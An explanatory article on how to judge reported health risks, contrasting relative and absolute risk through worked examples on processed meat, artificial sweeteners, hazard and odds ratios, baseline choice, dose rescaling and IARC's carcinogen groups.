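# Relative and absolute risk: how to judge a reported health risk from a common exposure

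## What does it mean that something raises a risk by 18%?

Relative risk and absolute risk are two ways of describing how much an exposure, such as a food, drink, habit or medicine, changes the chance of a disease. Relative risk is the chance of the disease in people with the exposure divided by the chance in people without it. An absolute figure is either the chance itself or the difference between the two chances, given in cases per thousand people or in percentage points. Health news tends to report the relative risk as a percentage change and leave out the chances themselves.

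In October 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed processed meat as a cause of cancer. News coverage reported 18% more colorectal cancer in people who ate about two ounces of it a day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What's the absolute risk of eating bacon?* (2015), many people take this to mean that a daily portion gives them an 18% chance of the cancer. UICC, the international union of cancer organisations, described the same mistake, with readers believing their odds were almost one in five. The agency actually reported a relative risk of 1.18, which means that people who ate the meat had 1.18 times the chance of people who didn't. Their chance of getting the cancer therefore depends on how large it was to begin with.

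In 2019 British media reported a 20% rise in bowel cancer among people who ate a lot of red meat. The BMJ's *Making a pig's breakfast of research reporting* (2019) gave the starting figure as 40 cases per 10,000 people who ate little of it, or 0.4%. A 20% rise takes 0.4% to 0.48%, which is eight more cases per 10,000 people. A reader who adds the 20 to the 0.4 gets 20.4%, more than 40 times the correct figure.

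That reader has mixed up percent with percentage points. A rise of 50% on a 10% risk gives 15%; a rise of 50 percentage points gives 60%. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, saw how easily the two run together when they tested readers of a BBC story. The readers had learned that a risk fell from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100, and the team asked them for the relative reduction. The commonest answer was 10%, the drop in percentage points, when the relative drop was 53%. (The researchers admit that their question was ambiguous, so some readers may have correctly answered a different one.)

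Clinical training doesn't prevent this mistake either. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, told 49 dentists in Rio de Janeiro that 4% of patients with untreated gum disease lose several teeth, and that a treatment cuts this by 25%. They then asked how many of 100 patients the treatment would save from losing several teeth. The correct answer is 1, a quarter of 4. The most common answer was 25, even though the dentists had been told the 4% figure.

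### Risk, rate and person-years

In epidemiology, risk is the probability of developing a disease. Rothman (2002) notes that people in the field often speak of an individual's risk. Elizabeth Platz, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, objects to that habit in *Cancer Risk Estimates*, a guide from the American Association for Cancer Research. She argues that a person either gets cancer or doesn't, and that a risk is the number of cases in a group divided by the number of people who could have become cases. The disagreement is mostly about words, since everyone measures risk in groups. A doctor who tells a patient that their risk is 2% is reporting how often the disease occurred among people of similar age, sex and habits.

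A risk also needs a time period. EUPATI's *Incidence*, a lesson for patients, defines the period as part of the result. Platz gives the example of men's lifetime risk of cancer, which is about 1 in 2. Some people hear that and expect half their male friends to be diagnosed within five years.

*Baseline risk* is the chance of the outcome, over a stated period, in comparable people without the exposure. In the red meat story, it was 0.4%. The *absolute increase* is the risk in exposed people minus the risk in unexposed people, which was 0.08 percentage points in that story.

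People join studies at different times, drop out, or die of something else, so researchers often measure how long people were observed instead of just counting them. One person observed for one year contributes one person-year. The *incidence rate* is the number of new cases divided by the total person-years, usually given per 100,000 person-years. In a toy example from *Common mistakes in biostatistics*, six smokers and six non-smokers are observed for a year, and in each group one person dies and one drops out. The risk of death is 1 in 6 in both groups. But the smoker died after six months and the non-smoker at the end of the year, so the smokers contributed 5 person-years and the non-smokers 5.5. The death rates are therefore 20 and 18 per 100 person-years.

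### A worked example: sweeteners and cardiovascular disease

Many claims about food and disease come from cohort studies. Researchers record what people eat, without assigning anyone a diet, then follow them for years and compare how often disease develops in people who ate more of something and people who ate less.

Debras, Chazelas and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial sweeteners and risk of cardiovascular diseases*, followed 103,388 French adults without cardiovascular disease or diabetes for a median of nine years. The participants belonged to NutriNet-Santé, a web-based cohort that opened in 2009. They recorded everything they ate and drank, with brand names, on three separate days at the start and again every six months. The team matched the brands to ingredient lists and laboratory measurements to estimate each person's daily sweetener intake in milligrams.

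In that time the team counted 1,502 first cardiovascular events. These included 143 heart attacks and 203 strokes, but also 477 angioplasties (procedures to widen narrowed arteries) and 598 transient ischaemic attacks, or mini-strokes.

About 63% of the participants consumed no sweeteners. The team split the rest at the median intake for their sex and called the upper half "higher consumers". The published incidence rate was 346 per 100,000 person-years in higher consumers and 314 in non-consumers.

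| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the rates | 346 ÷ 314 | 1.10 |
| Difference between the rates | 346 − 314 | 32 per 100,000 person-years |
| Person-years per extra case | 100,000 ÷ 32 | about 3,100 |
| Extra cases per 1,000 people over ten years | 10,000 × 32 ÷ 100,000 | about 3 |

*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) divides such figures into ratio measures, like the 1.10, and difference measures, like the 32. The same data support the headlines "10% more heart disease and stroke" and "three more cases per thousand people in ten years". Both are accurate if sweeteners cause the whole gap.

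The last row works because 1,000 people over ten years make 10,000 person-years. Multiplying a rate by time slightly overestimates the risk, since a person can have a *first* event only once. *Population attributable fraction*, a paper on estimating deaths, corrects for this with the formula risk = 1 − e^(−rate × time). Over ten years, the formula gives 30.9 cases per 1,000 non-consumers and 34.0 per 1,000 higher consumers. The difference is 3.1 instead of 3.2, so simple multiplication is accurate enough at rates this low.

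The *number needed to harm* is the number of people who must be exposed for a stated period for one extra case to occur. It is one divided by the absolute increase in risk. Here that is 1 ÷ 0.0031, so roughly 320 people would have to consume sweeteners at the higher level for ten years for one extra cardiovascular event to occur. Doctors use the same calculation for the benefits of a treatment, and *Number Needed to Treat (or Harm)* recommends it because it already accounts for the underlying risk.

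The two rates, 314 and 346 per 100,000 person-years, don't fit the cohort's totals, though. Dividing its 1,502 events by its 904,206 person-years gives an overall rate of 166 per 100,000, about half the rate in either group. An overall rate must fall between the group rates, so 314 and 346 can't be simple counts divided by person-years. Perhaps the team standardised them to an older population, but the paper gives no method. If the ratio of 1.10 holds and the baseline is nearer 166, the extra is about 1.7 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. It is safest to read the "about 3" as "somewhere between 1 and 4, if the ratio is right".

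The difference also varies by type of cardiovascular disease. For strokes and mini-strokes alone, the rates were 195 and 150, a difference of 45, which is larger than the difference for all cardiovascular disease. In the study, total sweetener intake had almost no association with coronary heart disease.

### The hazard ratio, and what adjustment does

The study's main result was a *hazard ratio* of 1.09. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event occurs, moment by moment, in exposed and unexposed people who have not yet had it. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, warn against reading it as a ratio of risks. In one of their invented trials, 5% of untreated patients relapse or die each year, and a drug halves that rate throughout. After five years the ratio of the risks is 0.53, not 0.50, and the gap grows with longer follow-up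 or more common events. The two ratios nearly agree when the event is rare. In the sweetener study the event rate was around 0.3% a year, so a reader can safely treat the 1.09 as a relative risk.

(A further relative, the *odds ratio*, compares the odds of an event, p/(1 − p), in two groups, and comes close to the relative risk only when the event is rare.)

The estimate of 1.09 had a 95% *confidence interval* of 1.01 to 1.18. Roughly, these are the true values that would fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts for chance but not for bias.

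A hazard ratio like this differs from a plain division of rates because it is *adjusted*. The higher consumers differed from the non-consumers in more than their sweetener intake. They were three years younger on average and more often women, which should mean less cardiovascular disease. They were also heavier and more likely to smoke (16.8% against 14.5%), which should mean more. The team's statistical model estimated how the rates would compare between people alike in age, sex, smoking, education, exercise, family history and a list of dietary habits. Kevin McConway, a statistician who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting possible link between artificial sweeteners and heart disease*, thought the adjustment was done well, but added that nobody can adjust for a factor they have no data on.

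The 1.09 and the 1.10 make different comparisons, so their closeness doesn't show that adjustment changed almost nothing. The 1.10 compares higher consumers with non-consumers. The 1.09 is the increase for each tenfold step in intake (strictly, in milligrams a day plus one). Going from no sweetener to 9 mg a day, about a fifth of a packet of table-top sweetener, multiplies the rate by 1.09, and going from 9 mg to 99 mg multiplies it by 1.09 again. The average higher consumer took in 78 mg a day, or about 200 mL of diet soda by an estimate that one of the researchers, Mathilde Touvier, gave in The Hospitalist. At that intake, the model gives a rate about 1.18 times the rate with no sweetener. The "9%" therefore understates the increase that the study implies for the people most likely to worry about it.

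The same team published the like-for-like comparison a month later in a short report. *Artificial sweeteners and risk of cardiovascular diseases in the prospective NutriNet-Santé cohort* (Debras, Chazelas and colleagues, 2022) gave an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.17 for higher consumers against non-consumers, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.35. Adjustment therefore raised the ratio from 1.10 to 1.17. The higher consumers were younger, which may have masked part of the association, but it is hard to be sure without knowing how the team calculated the 314 and 346.

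At the baseline of 314, a ratio of 1.17 means about 5 extra cases per 1,000 people over ten years, with an interval of 0.3 to 11. A one-line summary would be misleading without that range, which runs from almost no extra cases to about one for every 90 people.

For acesulfame potassium, the adjusted and unadjusted results for coronary heart disease are very different. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.40, but the published incidence rates were 167 and 164 per 100,000 person-years. Applying the 40% increase to the rate of 164 gives 66 extra cases per 100,000 person-years, while the rates differ by only 3. The tenfold step, if anything, makes the mismatch worse, because the study's higher consumers averaged 22 mg of acesulfame potassium a day, which is more than one step. Adjustment may account for some of the mismatch, since the model for each sweetener also adjusted for intake of the others.

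### One relative risk, three baselines

Suppose three exposures each raise the risk of some disease by 50%, a relative risk of 1.5, but the ten-year baseline risks differ greatly.

| Baseline risk | Risk with the exposure | Extra cases per 100,000 people | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 in 100 | 500 | 200 |
| 1 in 5 | 3 in 10 | 10,000 | 10 |

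The percentage is the same in every row, but the number of people harmed differs by a factor of 20,000. Someone who knows only the "50%" can't tell which row applies.

A larger percentage increase can add less risk. Platz compares a rare cancer, with a lifetime baseline risk of 0.5%, and a common one, with a baseline of 13%. If heavy drinking multiplies the rare cancer's risk by five, that risk rises to 2.5%, an increase of 2 percentage points. If drinking multiplies the common cancer's risk by only 1.6, that risk rises to 20.8%, an increase of 7.8 points.

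Her figures are hypothetical, but Cancer Research UK's *Absolute versus relative risk* (2013) took a similar pair from the news. One study linked CT scans in childhood to a tripling of the risk of brain tumours and leukaemia. Both are so rare in children that this meant about one extra case of each per 10,000 children scanned. Another study linked one alcoholic drink a day to a 5% rise in women's risk of breast cancer. The charity thought the 5% rise was perhaps the greater concern. Arithmetic supports that view, since a 5% rise adds more than one case per 10,000 women if the baseline risk is above 20 in 10,000, and breast cancer is far more common than that over a lifetime.

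A reader who sees a percentage can start with how common the disease is in comparable people without the exposure, because if it is very rare, that alone may show that the increase is too small to matter. The next thing to check is what amount the figure refers to, which might be a daily can of soda or a tenfold increase in exposure. Together, these let the reader work out the increase in cases per thousand people or in lost life. Whether the exposure causes the increase can wait until last, because that is usually the hardest question to settle, and when the increase is small enough the answer may not change what anyone does.

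## Which baseline should the relative risk be applied to?

The baseline risk of bowel cancer depends on the group of people and the period it covers, so a reader has to pick the baseline that fits the question. An Australian in their early thirties has about a 14 in 100,000 chance of being diagnosed in a given year, while a Norwegian has about a 1 in 10 chance over a lifetime. An 18% increase adds fewer than 3 cases per 100,000 people to the first figure and nearly 2 cases per 100 people to the second.

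### Age, country and illness

The easiest baseline to find is usually an annual rate. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency, estimates an annual rate for each five-year age group, and the table below uses the 2025 rates from its *Number of new cases*. Adding the rates for ten consecutive years of age gives an approximate ten-year risk. For people in their sixties, that is 5 × 94.4 + 5 × 106.9, or about 1,007 cases per 100,000, which is about 10 per 1,000.

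| Age | New cases per 100,000 people a year | Ten-year risk per 1,000 people | Extra cases per 1,000 from an 18% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 14 to 24 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 40–49 | 25 to 39 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 50–59 | 68 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 60–69 | 94 to 107 | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| 70–79 | 152 to 156 | 15.4 | 2.8 |

The ten-year risk is eight times as high for people in their seventies as for people in their thirties. Sex also matters, as the same calculation gives 12 per 1,000 for men in their sixties and 8 per 1,000 for women of the same age.

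A lifetime risk doesn't show this pattern. In the UK, people aged 75 and over account for 43% of new bowel cancers, according to Cancer Research UK's *Bowel cancer incidence statistics*. Much of a 40-year-old's lifetime risk is therefore at least 35 years away. Lifetime risk still matters, but someone deciding about the next ten years needs the ten-year figure.

Baselines also go out of date. AIHW's *An overview of colorectal cancer in Australia* gives 213 cases per 100,000 people aged 50 and over in 2000 and an estimated 142 in 2024, a fall that coincided with national screening. Among people under 50, the rate rose from 7 to 12 over the same years. Using the 2000 figures for 2024 would overstate the risk for older people by half and understate it for younger people.

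The differences between countries are even larger. Researchers at China's National Cancer Center estimated lifetime risks for 185 countries, and AJMC's *CRC Lifetime Risk Highest in More Developed Nations* (2026) reports their figures as 10.3% in Norway, 2.7% worldwide and 0.57% in the least developed countries. Some of that gap arises because fewer people in poor countries live to the ages at which bowel cancer is common. But the gap remains large in the Cancer Atlas' *Colorectal Cancer*, which uses age-standardised rates to adjust for differences in countries' age mix. These range from under 5 per 100,000 in India and Sierra Leone to over 45 in Denmark and Norway. The low figures are less certain because records are patchy. About 23% of the world's population lives where cancer registries give no usable data, and the Chinese team filled those gaps with data from neighbouring regions.

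A national figure can be too low for a reader with an existing illness or a family history of disease. Cancer Research UK's *Risk factors* lists type 2 diabetes, inflammatory bowel disease, and bowel cancer in a parent, sibling or child among the things that raise a person's risk of bowel cancer. Some inherited conditions raise it substantially. People in these groups need a baseline from a study of people like them, or from their doctor.

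Everyone else can look to national agencies for a baseline. AIHW publishes Australian cancer risks up to ages 5, 10, 15 and so on. In the United States, the National Cancer Institute's SEER programme gives a lifetime bowel cancer risk of 3.9% in its *Statistics at a Glance*, and its SEER*Explorer tool breaks rates down by age, sex and race. Cancer Research UK has similar data, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency has a database for comparing countries, called Cancer Today. The unexposed group in the study itself can also serve as the baseline if those people resemble the reader in age and health.

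### The average already includes exposed people

A national risk figure includes people who already have the exposure, so multiplying it by the relative risk counts part of the effect twice.

The correction takes a little algebra. Let A be the average risk, U the risk in unexposed people, and p the share of the population with the exposure. Exposed people have a risk of RR × U, where RR is the relative risk, and everyone else has a risk of U. The average is therefore

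A = p × RR × U + (1 − p) × U = U × (1 + p(RR − 1)),

and dividing gives

**U = A / (1 + p(RR − 1)).**

Lung cancer shows how much this can matter. Bach, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Is the risk of cancer in Australia overstated?*, estimated that 5.8% of Australian men get a lung cancer diagnosis by age 85. Men who smoke have about 20 times the risk of men who don't, according to English and Slevin (2015), in *How to interpret IARC findings on red and processed meat*. Multiplying the two gives 116%, which can't be a probability. Suppose instead that 15% of men smoke. Then 1 + 0.15 × 19 is 3.85, the non-smokers' risk is 5.8 ÷ 3.85, or 1.5%, and the smokers' risk is about 30%. (This is rough, since it treats former smokers as if they had never smoked.)

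The correction is much smaller for the increases that food studies report. The average risk is at most the unexposed risk multiplied by the relative risk, so with a relative risk of 1.18 it is at most 18% too high, even if everybody is exposed. English and Slevin made the same correction for processed meat, guessing that a quarter of Australians ate it daily. They admitted that the guess was probably wrong, but said that changing it barely affected the result.

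When the exposure is common and the effect is larger, the choice of baseline matters again. In *At what age should people with obesity start colorectal cancer screening?*, Seum, Mandic and colleagues (2026) estimated the age at which people with obesity reach the risk that an average person has at 45, when screening starts in the United States. They had odds ratios by weight but only an average risk for the whole population, so they assumed that overweight people have the average risk. This put the age for Americans with obesity at 41. When they assumed instead that people of normal weight have the average risk, the age was 38.

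A third way is to extend the formula to several levels of exposure by weighting each group's ratio by its share. The paper reports that 46.4% of Americans aged 40 to 59 have obesity, and gives odds ratios of 1.32 for overweight and 1.88 for obesity, against normal weight. On these figures, people with obesity have between 1.2 and 1.35 times the average risk, however the remaining 53.6% are split between normal weight and overweight. The team's main analysis used 1.42, so 41 is probably a little too early for Americans, and 38 is further off.

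### Hazard ratios and lifetime risks

In the sweetener cohort, the hazard ratio was close to the relative risk because events were rare. But many diseases are common over a lifetime, and doubling the rate of a common disease less than doubles the chance of ever getting it.

The earlier formula for turning a rate into a risk, 1 − e^(−rate × time), gives the right conversion. It means that the share of people who escape the disease is e^(−rate × time), which is also 1 minus the baseline risk. Multiplying the rate by the hazard ratio (HR) multiplies the exponent, and that raises the share who escape to the power of the hazard ratio. So

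**exposed risk = 1 − (1 − baseline)^HR.**

With a 6% baseline and a hazard ratio of 1.18, the exposed risk is 1 − 0.94^1.18, or 7.0%. Simple multiplication gives 7.1%, so the shortcut is accurate enough. With a 40% baseline and a hazard ratio of 1.13, the formula gives about 44% and multiplication gives 45%. This error matters because the quantity of interest is the increase in risk, which is 3.9 percentage points by the formula and 5.2 by multiplication, so the shortcut overstates it by a third.

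Some baselines are this high. Cancer Research UK's *Lifetime risk of cancer* puts the chance of any cancer at 43% for women and 45% for men born in the UK in 1961. The lifetime risk of death is 100%, so a higher death rate can only make deaths happen earlier, and researchers need life tables to express the effect as lost life.

The formula assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the period. It also assumes that nobody dies of something else first, which is a big assumption for diseases of old age. AIHW's *Changes to the cancer risk data and guidance using the risk methods* illustrates this with two invented conditions. Each year, condition X develops in 0.5% of people aged 10 to 14, and condition Y develops in 0.5% of people aged 85 to 89. If we ignore deaths from other causes, the risk of each is 2.47%. With Australian death rates from 1982, the risk of X is still about 2.5%,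 but the risk of Y drops to 0.48% because most people died before they could get it. By 2015, the risk of Y had risen to 1.06% because more people were reaching 85, although the disease was no more common at any given age.

Bach and colleagues measured the same effect for real cancers. AIHW's published risk of bowel cancer by age 85 was 9.0% for men and 6.4% for women in 2013. After allowing for other causes of death, the team estimated 7.0% and 5.5%. The difference was larger for men, who are more likely to die early of other causes. AIHW has published both kinds of figure since 2020. It suggests using risk to age 75 for a general audience, because deaths from other causes distort that figure less.

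This is why sources give different figures for what looks like the same risk. English and Slevin used 8.2% as the bowel cancer risk of Australians who live to 85. AIHW estimated the risk by age 85 at 6.0% for 2015, after allowing for other deaths, and 4.8% for 2024, after a further fall in the rate. A reader comparing two such figures needs to check the end age, the year and whether each figure allows for other deaths before concluding anything about the disease.

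Deaths from other causes can also distort the effect of an exposure. If a habit doubles the rate of bowel cancer but also kills many people of heart disease in their sixties, fewer people with the habit live to the ages when bowel cancer is common. Their lifetime risk of bowel cancer could rise by much less than the rate does, or even fall, although the habit harms them.

### Odds ratios

Odds ratios need a similar conversion, and the error from skipping it can be much larger. The steps are to convert the baseline risk to odds, multiply by the odds ratio, and convert the result back to a risk. A 50% baseline risk means odds of 1 (one person with the outcome for each person without it). An odds ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 1.5, which is a risk of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. The relative risk is therefore 1.2. Reading the odds ratio as "50% more likely" would give a risk of 75%.

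At a 1% baseline, an odds ratio of 1.5 gives a risk of 1.49%, so the relative risk is 1.49, almost the same as the odds ratio. The two differ more when the outcome is common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes a trial in which 73.8% of people with a fever took a malaria test if they had a subsidy, against 51% without one. The relative risk is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7. In another study in the same paper, point-of-care testing cut antibiotic use from a baseline of 78%. The relative risk was 0.82 and the odds ratio 0.50, so a reader who took the odds ratio for a relative risk could mistake an 18% reduction for a halving.

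The best-known case is a 1999 experiment on race, sex and heart care by Kevin Schulman and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They showed 720 doctors recorded interviews with actors playing patients with chest pain, and asked whether each patient should have cardiac catheterisation, which uses a thin tube threaded into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. The odds ratio of referral was 0.6 both for black patients compared with white patients and for women compared with men. News reports said that doctors were 40% less likely to refer black people and women.

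Later that year Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch worked out the actual referral rates. They were 84.7% for black patients and 90.6% for white patients, and also 84.7% for women and 90.6% for men. That is a relative risk of 0.93, so doctors were 7% less likely to refer black patients than white patients, and women than men. The whole difference came from black women, whom doctors referred at a rate of 78.8%, about 12 percentage points below the 90.6% rate for white men, black men and white women.

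The same data give another valid relative risk besides the 7%, based on the patients whom the doctors did not refer. These were 15.3% of black patients and 9.4% of white patients, so black patients were 63% more likely to miss out. The size of an odds ratio doesn't depend on which outcome is counted in this way, since swapping the outcome just turns 0.6 into 1 divided by 0.6.

### Does the same ratio hold in a different group?

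The arithmetic so far assumes that a ratio measured in one group holds in another. Statisticians disagree about which measure is most likely to stay the same across groups, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a study finds a disease in 10% of unexposed people and 15% of exposed people. The table shows what each measure predicts for exposed people in groups with other baseline risks. The survival ratio is the chance of not getting the disease with the exposure divided by the chance without it, here 0.85 ÷ 0.90.

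| Measure carried over | Value in the study | Baseline 1% | Baseline 40% | Baseline 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.5 | 1.5% | 60% | 120% |
| Odds ratio | 1.59 | 1.6% | 51% | 86% |
| Absolute increase | 5 points | 6% | 45% | 85% |
| Survival ratio | 0.944 | 6.5% | 43% | 81% |

All four measures give the same number of extra cases at the study's own baseline of 10%. At a baseline of 1%, they fall into two sets, and one set gives about ten times as many extra cases as the other.

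The case for relative measures is mostly empirical. When researchers have tested one treatment in many places with different baselines, they can check which measure varies least. Jonathan Deeks did this across several hundred systematic reviews in 2002 and found that absolute differences varied more from trial to trial than relative risks or odds ratios did. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends applying a relative risk to an assumed baseline. Charles Poole and colleagues objected in 2015 that the usual statistical tests detect variation in differences more readily than variation in ratios, which could make ratios look steadier than they are. The evidence is also less informative about harmful exposures, because most trials test treatments meant to prevent something bad.

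Suhail Doi and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should give up the relative risk and carry over the odds ratio instead. One of their main reasons is that a relative risk can predict an impossible risk, such as the 120% in the table. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* states that a relative risk can't exceed one divided by the baseline. At a baseline of 50%, the largest possible value is 2, so a relative risk of 3 from a low-risk group can't hold there. An odds ratio has no such limit and never predicts a risk above 100%.

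That is a good reason to distrust relative risks at high baselines, but it doesn't show that odds ratios stay constant. A measure that could have the same value at every baseline may still vary in practice. Mengli Xiao and colleagues made this argument and reported that odds ratios also varied with baseline risk in a large collection of Cochrane meta-analyses.

In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, had instead recommended the ordinary relative risk for things that prevent an outcome and the survival ratio for things that cause one. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, argue that biology can justify her rule. Their example is penicillin, which can cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Suppose that 1% of people are susceptible to this reaction, and that their susceptibility is unrelated to their other causes of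 anaphylaxis. In a group with a background risk of 0.01%, penicillin raises the risk to about 1%, a relative risk of around 100. In a group with a background risk of 1%, it raises the risk to about 2%, a relative risk of 2. The survival ratio is 0.99 in both groups, because it equals the share of people who aren't susceptible.

The same reasoning supports the relative risk for prevention. If a drug stops rheumatic fever in a fixed share of the people who would otherwise get it, the relative risk is the same whatever the baseline. For this reasoning to hold, Huitfeldt and colleagues say, the exposure must never prevent the outcome in anyone it might otherwise harm, and susceptibility must be equally common in both groups and unrelated to the background risk. They call some of these assumptions strong, and a reader of a food study can rarely check them.

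When a disease is rare, the dispute over odds ratios matters little to a reader. It matters more whether an exposure raises risk by a constant ratio or by a roughly constant absolute amount. For example, a 35-year-old might read that a food raised bowel cancer risk by 18% in a study of people in their sixties. If the ratio is constant, the food adds 0.3 cases per 1,000 people over ten years at the reader's age, compared with 1.8 if the absolute increase is the same as for people in their sixties.

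The smaller number is the better guess for most cancers. Cancer Research UK attributes the rise in cancer with age largely to DNA damage that builds up over time. An exposure that adds to that damage or speeds it up should cause more cases in people who already have more of it, which is closer to a constant ratio than to the penicillin example. But this is a guess about mechanism, so it is safer to use a study of people whose baseline risk is close to the reader's own.

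## How much exposure is meant, and what does a carcinogen label say about size?

A relative risk compares the risks at two amounts of exposure, so a reader needs to know both amounts before applying it to their own habits. Some researchers give the ratio for a fixed step, such as each additional 50 g of meat or cup of coffee a day. Others split participants into fifths by intake and compare the top fifth with the bottom fifth, or compare everyone who consumes something with everyone who doesn't.

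The headline percentage depends on which amounts are compared, even when the food has the same effect. Suppose that each extra 50 g a day of a food multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.18, and that people who eat the food average 40 g a day. The fifth who eat the most average 80 g, and the fifth who eat the least average 10 g.

| Comparison | Difference in daily intake | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
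| Per 50 g a day | 50 g | 1.18 |
| Top fifth against bottom fifth | 70 g | 1.26 |
| Any against none | 40 g | 1.14 |

Increases of 18%, 26% and 14% all describe the same effect here, though they look like conflicting results from three studies. Phrases like "high consumers" also leave out the amounts. In the sweetener cohort, the average "higher consumer" took in the equivalent of less than a can of diet soda a day.

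Readers also need to translate weights into amounts of food. In *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication*, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2016) found that news stories equated 50 g of processed meat with anywhere from two to six strips of bacon. By those estimates, someone who eats two strips a day could be eating anywhere from a third of the study's dose to all of it, so weighing the food or reading the packet is more reliable.

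### Rescaling the ratio to another intake

Few people eat exactly the amount in the headline. If equal steps in intake always multiply the risk by the same factor, which statisticians call a log-linear relation, then

**relative risk at own dose = RR^(own dose ÷ study dose).**

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, gave a relative risk of bowel cancer of 1.18 for each 50 g of processed meat eaten daily. Someone who eats 50 g twice a week averages 14.3 g a day. Scaled to that amount, the relative risk is 1.18^(14.3/50), or 1.048, an increase of about 5%. For Australians in their sixties, whose ten-year risk is about 10 per 1,000, eating 50 g twice a week means about half an extra case per 1,000 people, compared with 1.8 for eating it daily.

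The formula also works for the ends of the confidence interval. IARC's interval of 1.10 to 1.28 becomes 1.03 to 1.07 at the lower intake. The formula can also estimate the benefit of cutting down, with the change in intake as the dose. Going from daily to twice weekly removes 35.7 g a day, and 1.18^(−35.7 ÷ 50) is 0.89, so the risk falls by about 11%.

When a study compares fifths, the study dose is the gap between the two groups' average intakes, which was 70 g in the invented example. Without those averages, readers can't rescale the reported ratio.

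### When the curve bends

The formula can give badly wrong results if the relation isn't log-linear. The table below gives four invented curves that all pass through a relative risk of 1.18 at 50 g a day.

| Shape of the curve | 14 g a day | 50 g a day | 100 g a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| Flat above 20 g | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Threshold at 30 g, log-linear above it | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.78 |
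| J-shaped, with less risk than at zero up to 25 g | 0.98 | 1.18 | 2.70 |

If the curve goes flat, the formula understates the risk of light eaters and overstates the risk of heavy eaters. With a threshold, it gives light eaters an increase that they don't have. With a J shape, it gets the direction wrong, since light eaters have a slightly lower risk than people who eat none. (The J-shaped row is a quadratic curve for the logarithm of the relative risk, and its figure for 100 g shows how quickly such a curve can climb outside the data.)

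The formula doesn't apply to the sweetener study, because the study's 9% increase was for each *tenfold* step in intake. Rescaling its 1.18 at 78 mg a day with the log-linear formula would give only 1.02 at 9 mg, instead of 1.09.

The shape of the dose-response curve for processed meat isn't settled. Sandman objects that "18% for every 50 grams" assumes a straight line from zero upwards with no floor or ceiling, which he thinks goes far beyond the evidence. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015) states that risk generally rose with the amount eaten, but that the data weren't sufficient to tell whether a safe level exists. The 18% came from an analysis of ten studies, so it is a fair summary for the range of intakes in those studies but less reliable for people who eat bacon once a month. Under IARC's rules, extending a dose relation beyond the available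 data is outside its experts' remit, and readers would do well to avoid it too.

The doubt matters less when we account for the baseline risk. For Australians in their sixties who eat 14 g a day, estimates from the four curves range from slightly fewer cases than normal to 1.3 extra cases per 1,000 people over ten years.

### "Per day" means a habit

An 18% increase "per 50 g a day" applies to people who usually eat that much, year after year, so a single bacon sandwich doesn't raise anyone's risk by 18%. About 6 in 100 people get bowel cancer in their lifetime. In a comment in Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015), the statistician David Spiegelhalter expected 7 cases if all 100 ate a three-rasher sandwich "every single day of their lives".

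If the habit lasts 50 years, 100 people eat about 1.8 million sandwiches between them for that one extra case. Spreading the harm evenly over the sandwiches is a simplification, but it gives a sense of how little one sandwich can matter.

Cohort studies don't observe whole lifetimes either, so a lifetime figure also assumes that the habit and its effect continue.

### IARC's groups grade evidence

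A carcinogen label does not specify a dose. IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent that can cause cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. Its experts judge whether an agent can cause cancer, which is called *hazard identification*, and sort agents into four groups by the strength of the evidence.

| Group | Label | Usual grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
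| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans | Tobacco smoking, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a mechanism | Red meat |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three | Aspartame |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Most other agents | Coffee, since 2016 |

"Sufficient" evidence in humans means that the experts have ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. "Limited" evidence means that a causal explanation is credible but they couldn't rule out chance, bias or confounding. For Group 2A, at least one of the two kinds of evidence must involve exposed people or human cells. The words "probably" and "possibly" rank the strength of the evidence and have no numerical meaning, so "probably" doesn't mean, say, a 70% chance.

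IARC often puts an agent in Group 3 because there is too little research to judge it, so the label doesn't mean the agent is safe. The statistician Kevin McConway, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC and JEFCA summary on aspartame*, counted just over a thousand classified agents in 2023, half of them in Group 3. IARC also had a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", until it revised its rules. Sandman found one chemical in it in 2015.

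McConway's example of 1,1,1-trichloroethane, an industrial solvent, shows that stronger evidence that a substance causes cancer doesn't necessarily mean a greater risk to the public. IARC moved the solvent from Group 3 to Group 2A in 2021 because there was more evidence. By then the danger to the public had fallen, because countries had cut its use sharply after listing it in 1989 as a chemical that destroys ozone.

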